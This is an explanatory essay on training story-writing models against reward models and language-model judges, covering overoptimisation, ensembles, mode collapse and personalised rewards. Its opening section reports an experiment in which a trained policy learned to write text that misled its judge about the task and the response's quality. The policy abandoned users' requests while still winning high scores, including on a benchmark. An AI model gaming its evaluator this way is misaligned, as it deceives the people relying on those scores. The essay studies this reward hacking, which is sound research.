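In March 2026 Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, published an experiment of the same design with language-model judges. Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They used about 164,000 examples of its scores for a wide range of answers to fine-tune judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating the reference judge's reasoning. The team then trained three small language models against the judges for up to 1,200 steps.

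Policies trained against judges that gave a score immediately mostly ended up with the top score of 9 from those judges, while their scores from the reference judge kept falling. With a larger judge, the reference scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell. The team also tried a drift penalty at four strengths with the 14-billion-parameter judge, and it did not prevent the fall either.

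With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter judges that reasoned, the reference judge's scores kept rising too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. But when the researchers read the outputs of one policy, built on the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1, they found that it no longer did what users asked. It had learned to write text that misled the judge about what the task required and how good the response was, and it did so consistently in the more than 100 outputs they inspected. The judge's instructions already warned it to look for text designed to win a high score, and several attempts to strengthen them didn't solve the problem.

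The same text also misled a judge that was not used in training. In the creative-writing portion of the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares answers to 250 requests with answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The policy scored 89.6%, just above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%), further above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%), and behind only OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). Anyone who saw only the ranking would think that a small model had become one of the best creative writers. A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared outputs in pairs, reached 90.8% by similar means.

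The first policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's set of difficult technical requests, which could mean that judges are easier to mislead about creative writing. But the second policy scored 86.2% on that set, so the evidence is weak. Policies built on the other two language models scored lower on the benchmark than the first Llama policy, so this outcome isn't inevitable. A judge newer than GPT-4.1 might detect the trick, although further training against that judge could produce another.

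The team saw none of this when it tested the judges on a fixed set of answers. The table shows each judge's agreement with the reference judge (Krippendorff's alpha times 100) and the reference judge's scores for the resulting policies.

| Judge | Agreement with reference judge | Reference judge's scores for trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, scores at once | 87.8 | Low |
| Same size, with rubrics from the reference judge | 89.7 | Low |
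| 4 billion, reasons without having imitated the reference judge | 85.1 | Low |
| 4 billion, reasons after imitating the reference judge | 85.9 | High |
| 8 billion, reasons after imitating the reference judge | 89.3 | High |

Policies trained against the judge with the highest agreement in the table scored poorly with the reference judge. The two 4-billion-parameter judges had agreement scores less than a point apart, but training against them led to opposite results. The fixed test contained only ordinary answers, none from a policy trained against these judges.

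Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge needs access to the reference judge's reasoning to train policies that the reference judge scores highly. A less encouraging explanation is that a judge that imitates another's reasoning may also acquire its weaknesses, so that text that misleads one will mislead the other. The experiment doesn't test this directly, but under either explanation, the high scores didn't show that the writing was good. Ruth and Martin, who disagree about almost everything in the widower stories, would both reject a response that contained no story, but a policy that had merely started to overuse a certain kind of ending would be much harder to catch.

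Training against a language-model judge can also go well. In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Chinese greetings. They refined the judge's instructions by testing it on bad greetings that another model wrote to be hard to spot. For common occasions such as New Year, human experts rated 57.6% of the model's greetings excellent before training and 95.0% after, close to the judge's own figure of 96.6%. For less common occasions, such as buying a car, the experts' figure rose from 53.8% to 92.4%.

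Part of this gain did not need a judge, since fine-tuning the same model on examples brought the experts' figures to 90.0% and 86.2%. Greetings are short and follow conventions that most readers share, so the experts had less to disagree about than they would with stories. The result shows that a judge's score and human opinion can rise together, at least with modest training in a narrow genre.

### When the reference judges disagree

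Almost all of these experiments measure decline against one reference judge chosen in advance. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the reference labels and what people want. Aouad and colleagues allow for noisy verdicts but assume that each answer has one true score. When the standard is contested, developers have to choose whose score to treat as true before they can measure decline.

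Suppose Ruth and Martin are the reference judges for a policy that learns from a reward model favouring spare prose. In this invented example, Ruth's scores follow the best-of-n formula with α = 1 and β = 0.1, while Martin's fall by 0.3 for every unit of distance.

| Distance d | Reward model | Ruth | Martin | Average of the two critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
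| 3 | 3.6 | 2.1 | −0.9 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 8.4 | 2.1 | −2.1 | 0.0 |

Ruth's scores are highest at a distance of 5, but Martin's fall from the first step, which implies that training should never have started. Their average is highest at 3.5 only because it weights the two critics equally. If Ruth's scores counted for 30% and Martin's for 70%, the peak would move to 1.5, and if hers counted for less than about 23%, training would not raise the average at all. A developer who stops at the peak of the average has therefore chosen how much each critic counts, even if the choice looks technical.

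Up to a distance of 5, each further step of training raises one critic's score and lowers the other's. Beyond 5, both scores fall, so no weighting of the two could justify training further. Developers can therefore follow one rule without settling the dispute, which is to stop once every reference judge's score is falling. The Llama policies in the Liu experiment had presumably gone well past that point for any human reader.

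Ruth's scores and Martin's fall for different reasons. Ruth likes spare prose, so the reward model works well for her until training begins to exploit its errors. The usual remedies, a larger reward model or more verdicts from people like her, should delay this. They wouldn't help Martin, because the reward model learned a standard he rejects, and learning it more accurately could make the stories worse for him.

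Real groups of judges may not diverge so sharply. In the Chakrabarty study, both experts and general readers viewed GPT-4o's writing more favorably after it was fine-tuned on an author's books, though that training involved no judge. To check whether groups diverge during training against a judge, developers would need to have each group score samples from several stages and keep the results separate.

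### Combining several reward models

One common defence is to train against an ensemble, a group of reward models whose scores the trainer combines. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, fitted five reward models to the same data, varying only the random starting values and the order of the examples. They compared three ways of combining the scores. The first takes the mean and the second takes the lowest. The third subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

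reward = mean of the scores − λ × variance of the scores

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the team reports results for λ = 0.5. The table applies all three rules to invented scores for four stories.

| Story | Five scores | Mean | Mean minus penalty | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and conventional | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Incoherent, overrated by one model | 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1 |
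| Incoherent, overrated by all | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Unusual, with the models divided | 4, 4, 3, 1, 1 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1 |

The mean ranks the first two stories equally because one model's mistake offsets the other four scores. Both stricter rules correct this. Training against a single reward model would push a system towards such stories whenever that model was the mistaken one.

In experiments by Coste and colleagues, the stricter rules showed no overoptimisation with best-of-n sampling from as many as 12,500 answers, and final reference scores were up to 30% higher than with a single reward model. When the team reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human judges, the advantage rose to about 75%, and using the plain mean did lead to overoptimisation. With reinforcement learning, the stricter rules also needed a small drift penalty to prevent overoptimisation.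 A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the quality of the result.

The third story in the table gets past every rule because all five models make the same mistake. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google studied this problem in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), using recorded human preferences. They pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds, then fitted five reward models to each version, giving 25 for each task and model size. The reward models in each group of 25 were almost equally accurate on a fixed test. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. As training against one reward model continued, the reward models agreed less and less about the outputs.

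Ensembles reduced overoptimisation in these experiments but did not stop it. They helped more when their members came from different pretraining runs. Policies trained for good summaries became wordy, policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and chat assistants gave formulaic answers. The members of each ensemble made similar errors, so there was little disagreement to penalise. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes the wider research in similar terms, and *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which uses a disagreement penalty in a recommendation system, acknowledges that the penalty does not correct shared bias.

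Reward models for fiction could learn shared errors directly from the verdicts they are trained on. Five models fitted to LitBench's Reddit votes might all mark down first-person narration, and their agreement would make them appear confident.

### What a penalty on disagreement does to unusual work

In the invented table, the unusual story has a higher mean than the conventional one but ranks below it under both stricter rules. Whether this is a fault depends on why the models disagree. If they disagree because their training data included few stories like the unusual one, caution may be sensible, since some strange stories are bad. But the penalty applies to good and bad strange stories alike, and training will move the policy towards work that resembles what judges have already compared.

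The models may also disagree because people do. Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, which resembles careless judging more than the settled difference between Ruth and Martin. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) argues that annotators' disagreement on subjective tasks contains structured information. It reports that a system adjusting to this disagreement better predicts the spread of human answers on four benchmarks, but it doesn't show how to turn a divided response into a reward.

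Choosing more varied ensemble members makes the difficulty worse. Suppose a developer fits one reward model to readers who like plain prose and another to readers who like lyrical prose. The two models will give different scores to any text that one group loves and the other dislikes. Taking the lowest score is meant to catch errors, but here it would settle a dispute about taste by favouring the safe text C from the earlier example of three texts.

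Some methods discard disputed cases instead of penalising them. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which trains against several language-model judges using rubrics, uses a mask to drop cases where the judges disagree and gives more weight to judges that are more confident in their ratings. Dropping a disputed story avoids pushing the policy away from it, but also discards the high ratings some judges gave it. A developer could instead fit a separate ensemble to each group of readers and penalise only disagreement within a group. That would keep differences between groups from counting as errors, though a story unlike anything a group had read could still be penalised.

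### Hydrogen jukeboxes

Some critics believe that training against hurried judges has already shaped the prose of well-known models. When DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, many people praised its creative writing. In *AI Can't Write Good Fiction*, Mills asked it for a story that might get into SmokeLong, a magazine of very short fiction. R1 wrote about a woman whose shadow comes loose and lies coiled under the kitchen table "like a serpent made of smoke".

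The blogger nostalgebraist complained in a post called "Hydrogen Jukeboxes" that R1 crams its stories with what Allen Ginsberg called eyeball kicks, flashy phrases that catch a reader's attention at once. Scott Alexander took up the argument on his blog Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, with examples from R1 and from an experimental story-writing model that OpenAI showed in 2025. In one example, a jar of laughter breaks and the sound pools on the floorboards.

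Readers can check parts of this against the samples, where the images often join something abstract to something physical. Another writer, Coagulopath, says R1 chooses from a stock of 20 to 30 generic images, such as echoes and whispers, and that its style becomes recognisable after about ten stories. These are impressions from examples that critics selected, and Astral Codex Ten gives no count of how often such images appear in R1's fiction compared with human writing of the same kind.

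Calling the images empty is a judgment of taste. Alexander says one line, about emotions "dyed and draped over sentences", basically makes sense and becomes irritating only because similar lines come every few sentences. Many readers admire "hydrogen jukebox", which is itself a strange pairing of words.

Alexander's explanation is conjecture. He writes that both models were "likely" trained on ratings from people with minimal training, and that a model with little capacity, under pressure to do well, learned superficial tricks that sound literary for half a second. He compares this to a Kenyan writer's account of learning lists of impressive words for a 40-minute school exam. The comparison makes it plausible that pressure to impress a marker can produce ornate prose, but it isn't evidence of how DeepSeek or OpenAI collected their ratings. Alexander also calls R1 a small model even by the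 standards of early 2025, but its 671 billion parameters made it large for an openly released model at the time.

Other explanations fit the same samples. Mills asked for a story that would impress the editors of a literary magazine, so R1 may have been writing what it predicted they would like. The judges may have been language models, some of which gave high marks to nonsense in Heilig's tests. Or the raters may have been careful readers with good taste. If they preferred stories with one striking image to stories with none, a reward model could have learned that more images are better, just as it can learn that longer answers are better. Training would then have added many more images than any of the raters wanted.

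An experiment could separate some of these possibilities. Researchers could ask one group of readers to compare stories after a quick reading and a similar group to compare them after reading each story twice. They could then fit a reward model to each group's verdicts and train a separate copy of the same starting model against each reward model. If only the copy trained on the quick verdicts filled its stories with such images, Alexander's explanation would gain support. If both did, hurry would not be the main cause. Even careful readers can't mark down an image for having appeared in the previous fifty stories if they compare only two at a time.

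## Why the trained outputs grow alike

Judges who compare two stories at a time can't penalise repetition across many, so each verdict can be sound even when the stories are poor as a collection. An editor who receives a thousand of them will notice the repetition, though a person who asks for a single story may never do so.

Suppose a model rotates through ten endings for the story about the widower. A judge gives 8 out of 10 to stories in which he puts one coat back and 7 to stories with any other ending. The model averages 7.1 but would average 8 if it always used the coat ending, so training favours that ending. But suppose a reader goes through ten of the stories in a row and finds a story worth only 4 if she has already met its ending. Ten stories with the coat ending give her 8 + 9 × 4 = 44 points in total, and ten with different endings give her 8 + 9 × 7 = 71.

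The training objective doesn't account for readers getting bored with similar outputs, so only the penalty for drifting from the starting model preserves variety, and that penalty can be weak. If judges prefer the coat ending to any other just 55% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a reward lead of ln(55/45), or about 0.2. Training with the penalty's weight, β, at 0.1 then multiplies its odds against each rival by about 7.4, which raises its share of the stories from 10% to 45%. A developer may want a narrow style, as the company Krea did for its opinionated image model, but in this example nobody chose to make the stories more alike.

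People who write with AI face a similar trade-off. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser in which AI help could raise the ratings of individual stories while making the stories more alike.

### A preference for the familiar

In the example, judges happened to like one ending slightly more. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that judges' preferences lean in a predictable direction, towards familiar text. They cite psychological research in which people came to like things through repeated exposure and thought easily processed statements truer and better. They call the resulting preference typicality bias and write the reward as

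reward = true value + α × ln(starting probability)

The starting probability is how likely a base model, one trained only to predict text, is to produce the work. It is used as a measure of familiarity, and α measures how strongly judges favour familiar work. A further noise term is the same for every answer to a request, so it cancels out when those answers are compared.

The earlier formula for a policy trained with a drift penalty is

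new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

Substituting the biased reward splits the exponential into two factors:

exp(reward / β) = exp(true value / β) × (starting probability)^(α/β)

Multiplying by the starting probability adds 1 to the exponent:

new probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true value / β)

If α is positive, the exponent is greater than 1, and outputs that were already common become even more common relative to the rest. The table shows the formula applied to three equally good endings.

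| Ending | Starting model | α equal to β | α five times β |
|---|---|---|---|
| He puts a coat back | 60% | 78% | 98.5% |
| He makes tea | 30% | 20% | 1.5% |
| He finds a letter | 10% | 2% | 0.002% |

When endings are otherwise equally good, judges favor the more familiar one, and training on their verdicts narrows the model's outputs toward it. Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse, because the mode of a distribution is its most probable value. More verdicts from the same judges would not prevent it, because even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve their bias toward the familiar, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes.

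### How strong is the preference?

To estimate α, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings, then tested whether the more probable answer was rated more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 with probabilities from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with those from GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. Moving from one standard deviation below average familiarity to one above raised an answer's predicted chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points. When the team used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

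These numbers can't be used directly in the exponent 1 + α/β, because the team fitted α to the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. In a 500-token story, an α of 0.57 for the average is equivalent to only about 0.001 for the total, so with β at 0.1 the exponent is about 1.01. The effect can still matter, because whole stories differ enormously in probability. If one story's average log-probability per token is 0.2 higher than another's, the bias multiplies its odds by exp(0.57 × 0.2 / 0.1), or about 3, on top of any advantage it already had.

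It is also unclear how much of α is bias. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer, and clear writing is often easier to predict. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research in which the quality of generated text fell at both ends of the probability range, so a judge who avoids the least probable text may be judging well. The HelpSteer answers were also not stories. If a reader sincerely prefers stories with a familiar shape, α describes her taste, and calling it an error assumes someone else's standard. The trained writers in the Chakrabarty study, who often chose against machine-like prose, might have an α near zero or even negative.

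### Asking for five jokes at once

Zhang, Yu and colleagues illustrate mode collapse with a model that is asked five separate times for a coffee joke and each time replies that the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged. Their remedy changes only the prompt, which now asks for five jokes together, each with its probability. The most typical answer to a request for one joke is the same joke every time, but the most typical set of five contains different jokes. In theory, also asking for probabilities should bring the set closer to the variety of the base model.

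They tested this on poems, stories and jokes, with 100 requests for each and 30 outputs per request, using models such as GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. To measure variety, they converted each output into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how similar the embeddings were. The scores below are averages across models, and higher scores mean more variety.

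| Task | One at a time | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Human raters also found outputs more varied when a model was asked for five with probabilities instead of one at a time. Thirty annotators per task rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), and the average rose from 1.90 to 2.39 for poems, from 2.74 to 3.06 for stories and from 1.83 to 3.01 for jokes. The quality scores Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave barely changed for poems but fell from 59.3 to 56.5 for stories.

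Most of the gain came from asking for several outputs together. The plain list achieved 59% of the full improvement for stories, 66% for poems and 89% for jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no clear advantage in asking for probabilities. On simple questions with many possible answers, GPT-4o reached 92.8% coverage when asked for up to 100 answers, but 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model did slightly better with probabilities.

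Asking for five jokes at once would probably produce more variety even if judges had no preference for the familiar and the outputs had grown alike for another reason.

### How similar different models' answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar answers were within and between models. They collected 50 answers from every model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, using settings that allowed considerable randomness, and reported 25 models in detail. In 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity between a model's own answers was above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means that the answers' embeddings point in the same direction.

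Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the study compares these figures with the wrong baseline, answers to unrelated requests. Those have similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2, but answers to the same request share a subject and often a format. A metaphor that compares time to a river will resemble one that compares it to a pickpocket, though the ideas are different. When they measured pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas,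 the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges that unrelated answers are not a matched baseline.

The two teams also disagree about metaphors for time. Jiang and colleagues describe two clusters of answers, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 answers from 15 newer models and had a language model label what each compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of them and weavers in 13.6%, with a long list of rarer comparisons. In the answers that Jiang and colleagues shared from 43 models, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. These results show one dominant metaphor and some rarer ones rather than two clusters, which is still little variety. But time was among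 the least varied of the 12 subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, and neither team asked people for metaphors. English speakers have long compared time to a river, and without human answers nobody can say how much of the 80% is peculiar to models.

### Ten thousand human stories and their machine versions

*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026), a project of the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind, compares human stories with machine ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash worked out a prompt that could have led to each of 10,272 published short stories. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 then wrote 51,336 stories from those prompts. Human and machine stories together averaged about 4,750 words. Another model proposed 304 features of storytelling, such as how often a plot jumps in time, and Gemini 3 Flash recorded them for every story.

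| Feature | Machine stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| No subplots | 79% | 57% |
| Emotion appears mainly as bodily sensation | 81% | 38% |
| Story names emotions directly | 8% | 29% |

Russell and colleagues measured variety by treating each story's features as a point in space. Human stories lay about a fifth further from their common centre than a typical model's stories did from theirs (33.2 against 27.4). The rarest tenth of the collection included 24.7% of the human stories but only 7.1% of the machine stories. The five models' centres were on average only 4.3 apart. By rough arithmetic, pooling all five models' stories would widen the spread by less than 1% over one model's, so a reader who switches between models gains little variety on these measures.

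The models' stories still differ. A classifier that used storytelling features but not style identified which of the six sources wrote a story 68.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for random guessing. Events escalated less in Claude's stories than in those from the other sources, and GPT's stories more often used gossip to move the plot.

The comparison favors the human stories in some ways. They came from many authors, while each model is in effect a single author writing thousands of stories, which would be expected to vary less. Publishers had also selected the human stories, perhaps partly for their originality. The models received only a short premise, derived from a finished human story, and had to invent everything it left out. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) therefore examines which features are connected to the prompt. It also warns that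 automatic measures of variety may miss distinctions that readers would notice.

### What the judges of the Unslop contest missed

In 2026 the company Hyperstition held the Unslop contest for fiction written with AI. The writer Gwern, quoted in Hacker News' *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*, reported that a large fraction of the stories could be read as allegories about chatbots. They typically dwelt on how powerless AI systems are and how morally important it is to give them more autonomy. Most of the judges had not noticed this while reading the semifinalists.

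The judges' experience fits the example of the ten endings, because an allegory that seems subtle in one story looks like a habit when it recurs in many. But readers can find an allegory almost anywhere once they look for one, and plenty of human fiction is about powerless people. Entrants also knew the contest was about AI, which may have influenced what they asked for. A stronger test would mix in human stories and have readers look for the same theme without knowing who wrote each story.

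In *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest*, a critic's early impression was that the stories were not slop but not especially good either, and the critic thought the same of much human fiction. ChatGPT rated the stories very highly. If language-model judges generally rate such stories highly, training a model on their scores could make a recurring theme more common without any judge detecting the repetition.

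### Other reasons models might agree

Models learn from overlapping collections of web pages and books, so they could produce similar stories even if no judge scored them. This overlap and the judge's preference for the familiar can also reinforce each other. Suppose one base model uses the three endings in the earlier table 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and another uses them 50%, 35% and 15% of the time. Two stories, one from each model, would have the same ending 42% of the time. If each model is then trained separately with α equal to β, the figure rises to 56%, and with α at five times β it rises to 88%. The pretraining data determine which ending the models converge on, and a stronger preference for the familiar makes them converge more closely.

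Developers also train models on text that other models wrote. Jiang and colleagues suggest such contamination as one possible reason why different companies' models resemble one another, but they leave the cause open. *Machining Friction*, by the Unslop semifinalist rhorst, describes a deliberate case in which the company Hyperstition released five thousand AI-written novels with friendly AI characters, hoping that models trained on them would behave well. A model that learns from another model's stories may also inherit the taste of whoever judged that other model, so a similarity that comes from training data can originate with a judge.

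Prompts account for part of the measured similarity, as the pairs of answers with different ideas show. Changing the sampling settings seems to help less. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites research finding that raising the temperature, which makes improbable words more likely, adds little novelty and more incoherence. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, a method meant to increase variety, and 61.2% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. They conclude that developers also need remedies during training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p may not increase variety, and that changing the prompt reliably does. A trained model can apparently still write the rarer stories. But most people will see whatever it writes by default, so the training that shaped the default is still at fault even if a better prompt exists.

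### Before and after preference training

Researchers have to compare a model before and after it learns from preferences to measure how much the judge makes its outputs alike. *Artificial Hivemind* and *StoryScope* tested finished models, and the Unslop contest judged finished stories, so none of them can separate the judge's influence from that of the data.

*Verbalized Sampling* compares stages of training and reports that variety fell during post-training (the stages that follow pretraining). Asking for several outputs with their probabilities recovered 66.8% of the base model's variety. Peter West and Christopher Potts, among others, have also compared base models with finished ones, in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025). But a finished model has usually also gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates example answers, so a fall in variety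 from the base model to the finished one may come from the examples, the judge or both.

Comparing models just before and just after the preference stage is more informative. Robert Kirk and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* and found that reinforcement learning from a reward model produced less varied outputs than supervised fine-tuning alone. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that supervised fine-tuning does not inherently reduce variety, and can move a model that is too uniform or too varied towards the variety of its examples. Together these results make it likely that preference training causes some of the narrowing. They do not show how much of it comes from judges preferring familiar work. A small preference for any particular ending can have the same effect when β is low,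 and so can rewarding the compromise text that wins when judges are divided.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* found that post-training made a language model's writing more predictable but barely moved its taste as a judge towards predictable writing. When the judge is a language model, replacing it with a version from before post-training would therefore probably do little to restore variety.

### Rewarding what is rare

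*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several ways developers try to preserve variety by changing the training. DivPO selects rare but high-quality answers, another method gives unusual answers more weight, and CRPO rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness.

In the typicality formula, a reward for rarity acts like a negative α. If it exactly offset the judges' preference for the familiar, the exponent would return to 1, and the three equally good endings would keep their starting shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. A larger reward would raise the rarest ending's share, even if writers had avoided that ending for good reason. Developers therefore have to decide how much to reward rarity, and readers with different tastes will dispute that too. They also need a judge that can tell a surprising sentence from a senseless one, but the models in Heilig's tests gave some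 of their highest marks to nonsense.

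## Personal rewards, juries, expert edits and rubrics as alternatives

A bonus for rare endings makes a system's stories more varied, but each story still gets one score for all readers, and readers with different tastes would disagree about the rare endings too. Some researchers therefore record how readers differ and use those differences in the reward. Others openly adopt one group's standard, or ask the judge for reasons that people can check.

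### Predicting a spread of scores

To deal with hidden context, the influences on a verdict that are missing from a reward model's input, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning. The model gives each story a range of possible scores, with a probability for each, instead of one number. In one version the scores follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, and the probability that a judge prefers story 1 to story 2 is

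Φ((m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

Comparisons can reveal the spread of readers' scores for a story, s, because results are less predictable when readers disagree about the story. If every reader scores a rival one point below the story's mean, the story wins 84% of the time when s is 1 and only 60% when s is 4. Careless judges also make results less predictable, so a wide spread doesn't prove that readers have different standards.

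Siththaranjan and colleagues see two uses for the spread. Developers can use it to detect when something outside the model's input is affecting the verdicts, and they can account for it in training, for example by using a cautious low estimate as the reward instead of the mean.

The second use still requires one number per story, and the choice of number matters a great deal. Suppose 60% of readers share Ruth's standard, 40% share Martin's, and the model has learned exactly how each group scores three stories. The table shows how often a trained policy would write each story if it had written all three equally often before training and β was 1.

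| Story | Ruth's group | Martin's group | Rewarding the mean | Rewarding the 10th percentile | Rewarding the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare | 8 | 3 | 58% | 11% | 49% |
| Ornate | 3 | 8 | 21% | 11% | 49% |
| Safe | 5 | 5 | 21% | 79% | 2% |

The cautious reward mostly produces the safe story, which is neither group's favourite. Caution makes sense when a low score means an answer could hurt somebody, but a low score for fiction usually means only that the reader would have preferred a different story. Rewarding the 90th percentile keeps both styles, but it would also favour a story that a tenth of readers overrated by mistake. Under either rule, the reward doesn't depend on whether Ruth or Martin is asking, so the system cannot match the style to the reader.

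The main objection is that a developer who knows the spread of readers' scores still has to decide whose scores to follow. But if the developer knows that a request divides readers, the system can ask which style the user wants. An average score would give no reason to ask. This approach depends on predicting the spread correctly, and in the earlier tests on chatbot answers, models that predicted a spread were only somewhat better than chance at identifying pairs of answers that readers disagreed about.

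### Choosing the jury

With jury learning, developers state whose verdicts count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) designed the method for classification in *Jury Learning*, but it extends easily to comparing pairs of stories. It needs a dataset that records who gave each verdict and some of their characteristics. A model learns from this dataset to predict each person's verdicts, and the developer allocates jury seats to people with chosen characteristics. For a new case, the system fills the seats with suitable people from the dataset, predicts how each would decide and averages the predictions. It repeats this with other draws and reports the median of the averages, with charts showing how the juries' results varied.

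In the earlier pool of critics, three-quarters shared Ruth's standard and chose the spare story nine times in ten. The rest chose it one time in ten, so it won 70% of the pooled verdicts. A jury of twelve, with six jurors for each standard, would give it 50% of their votes. The two stories would then get equal rewards, and training would preserve the starting model's balance between them.

If the developer moves a single seat to Ruth's side, the spare story's predicted share rises to (7 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.1) / 12, or about 57%, which is a lead of 0.27 under the Bradley–Terry formula. With equal starting shares and β at 0.1, the policy would then write the spare story 94% of the time. A jury can protect a minority from being outnumbered, but hard training makes the policy write almost entirely what a small majority of seats prefers.

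The method also relies on the recorded characteristics to predict people's standards. Ruth and Martin could have the same age, nationality and degree, so reserving seats for "experienced critics" would not ensure that both were represented. A developer could instead ask everyone to judge the same set of stories and allocate seats by the pattern of their answers. The seats would then reflect differences in taste more closely, though the developer would still decide how many each pattern gets.

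The verdicts of a jury and of a pooled dataset both depend on who does the judging. In a pooled dataset, the judges are whoever accepted the work, weighted by how many pairs each person judged. A developer who chooses a jury could keep changing its members until it gave the desired verdict, but if the membership is stated, critics can at least dispute specific choices.

### A reward for each reader

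If Ruth and Martin each have their own reward, the system can give her the spare story and him the ornate one. But one reader supplies few verdicts to learn from. A common solution is to train one model on everybody's verdicts, with the reader's identity as an extra input. The model can then learn what readers share from all the verdicts, and needs each reader's own verdicts only to learn how that reader differs.

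*Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-Judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* (Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge of this kind built at Adobe. For each of the 48 stories in the data, three experts answered five yes-or-no questions about originality and flexibility, such as whether the story's form was original, and explained their answers. This gave 720 verdicts.

The judge first estimates a verdict from the story, the question and the expert's identity. It then makes a second estimate, replacing the identity with the expert's written explanation. The difference between the two estimates, called curiosity, measures how unexpected the explanation was. The model is also trained to identify who wrote each explanation, so that it learns how the experts' reasoning differs. A classifier then predicts yes or no from the story, the question and the curiosity score.

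A 7-billion-parameter model agreed with the expert more when trained with the new method than with ordinary fine-tuning (Cohen's kappa of 0.43 versus 0.17). Three smaller models improved by similar amounts. When the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model on four questions and tested it on the fifth, kappa rose from 0.24 to 0.51. GPT-5, given one example of the expert's judgments, had a correlation of 0.24 with the expert's verdicts, compared with 0.61 for the best of the new judges.

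These gains may be misleading. An explanation usually reveals the verdict, since an expert who calls the plot a cliché has probably answered no. The paper's description of testing lists only the story and the question as inputs, but its formula for the curiosity score includes the explanation. If the judge was given the explanation during testing, it had a large advantage over competing methods given only the story. Predicting a new user's verdict on a story they haven't read would be much harder, because the user would not yet have explained anything.

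Krea, an image-generation company, says its future models will learn each user's aesthetic preferences and improve with use. This is only a stated plan, so it isn't evidence that the approach works.

### Flattery and narrowing

Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues tested how well their judge predicted verdicts but did not train a writing system against it. Training against a personal reward could cause two problems that an accuracy test would not reveal.

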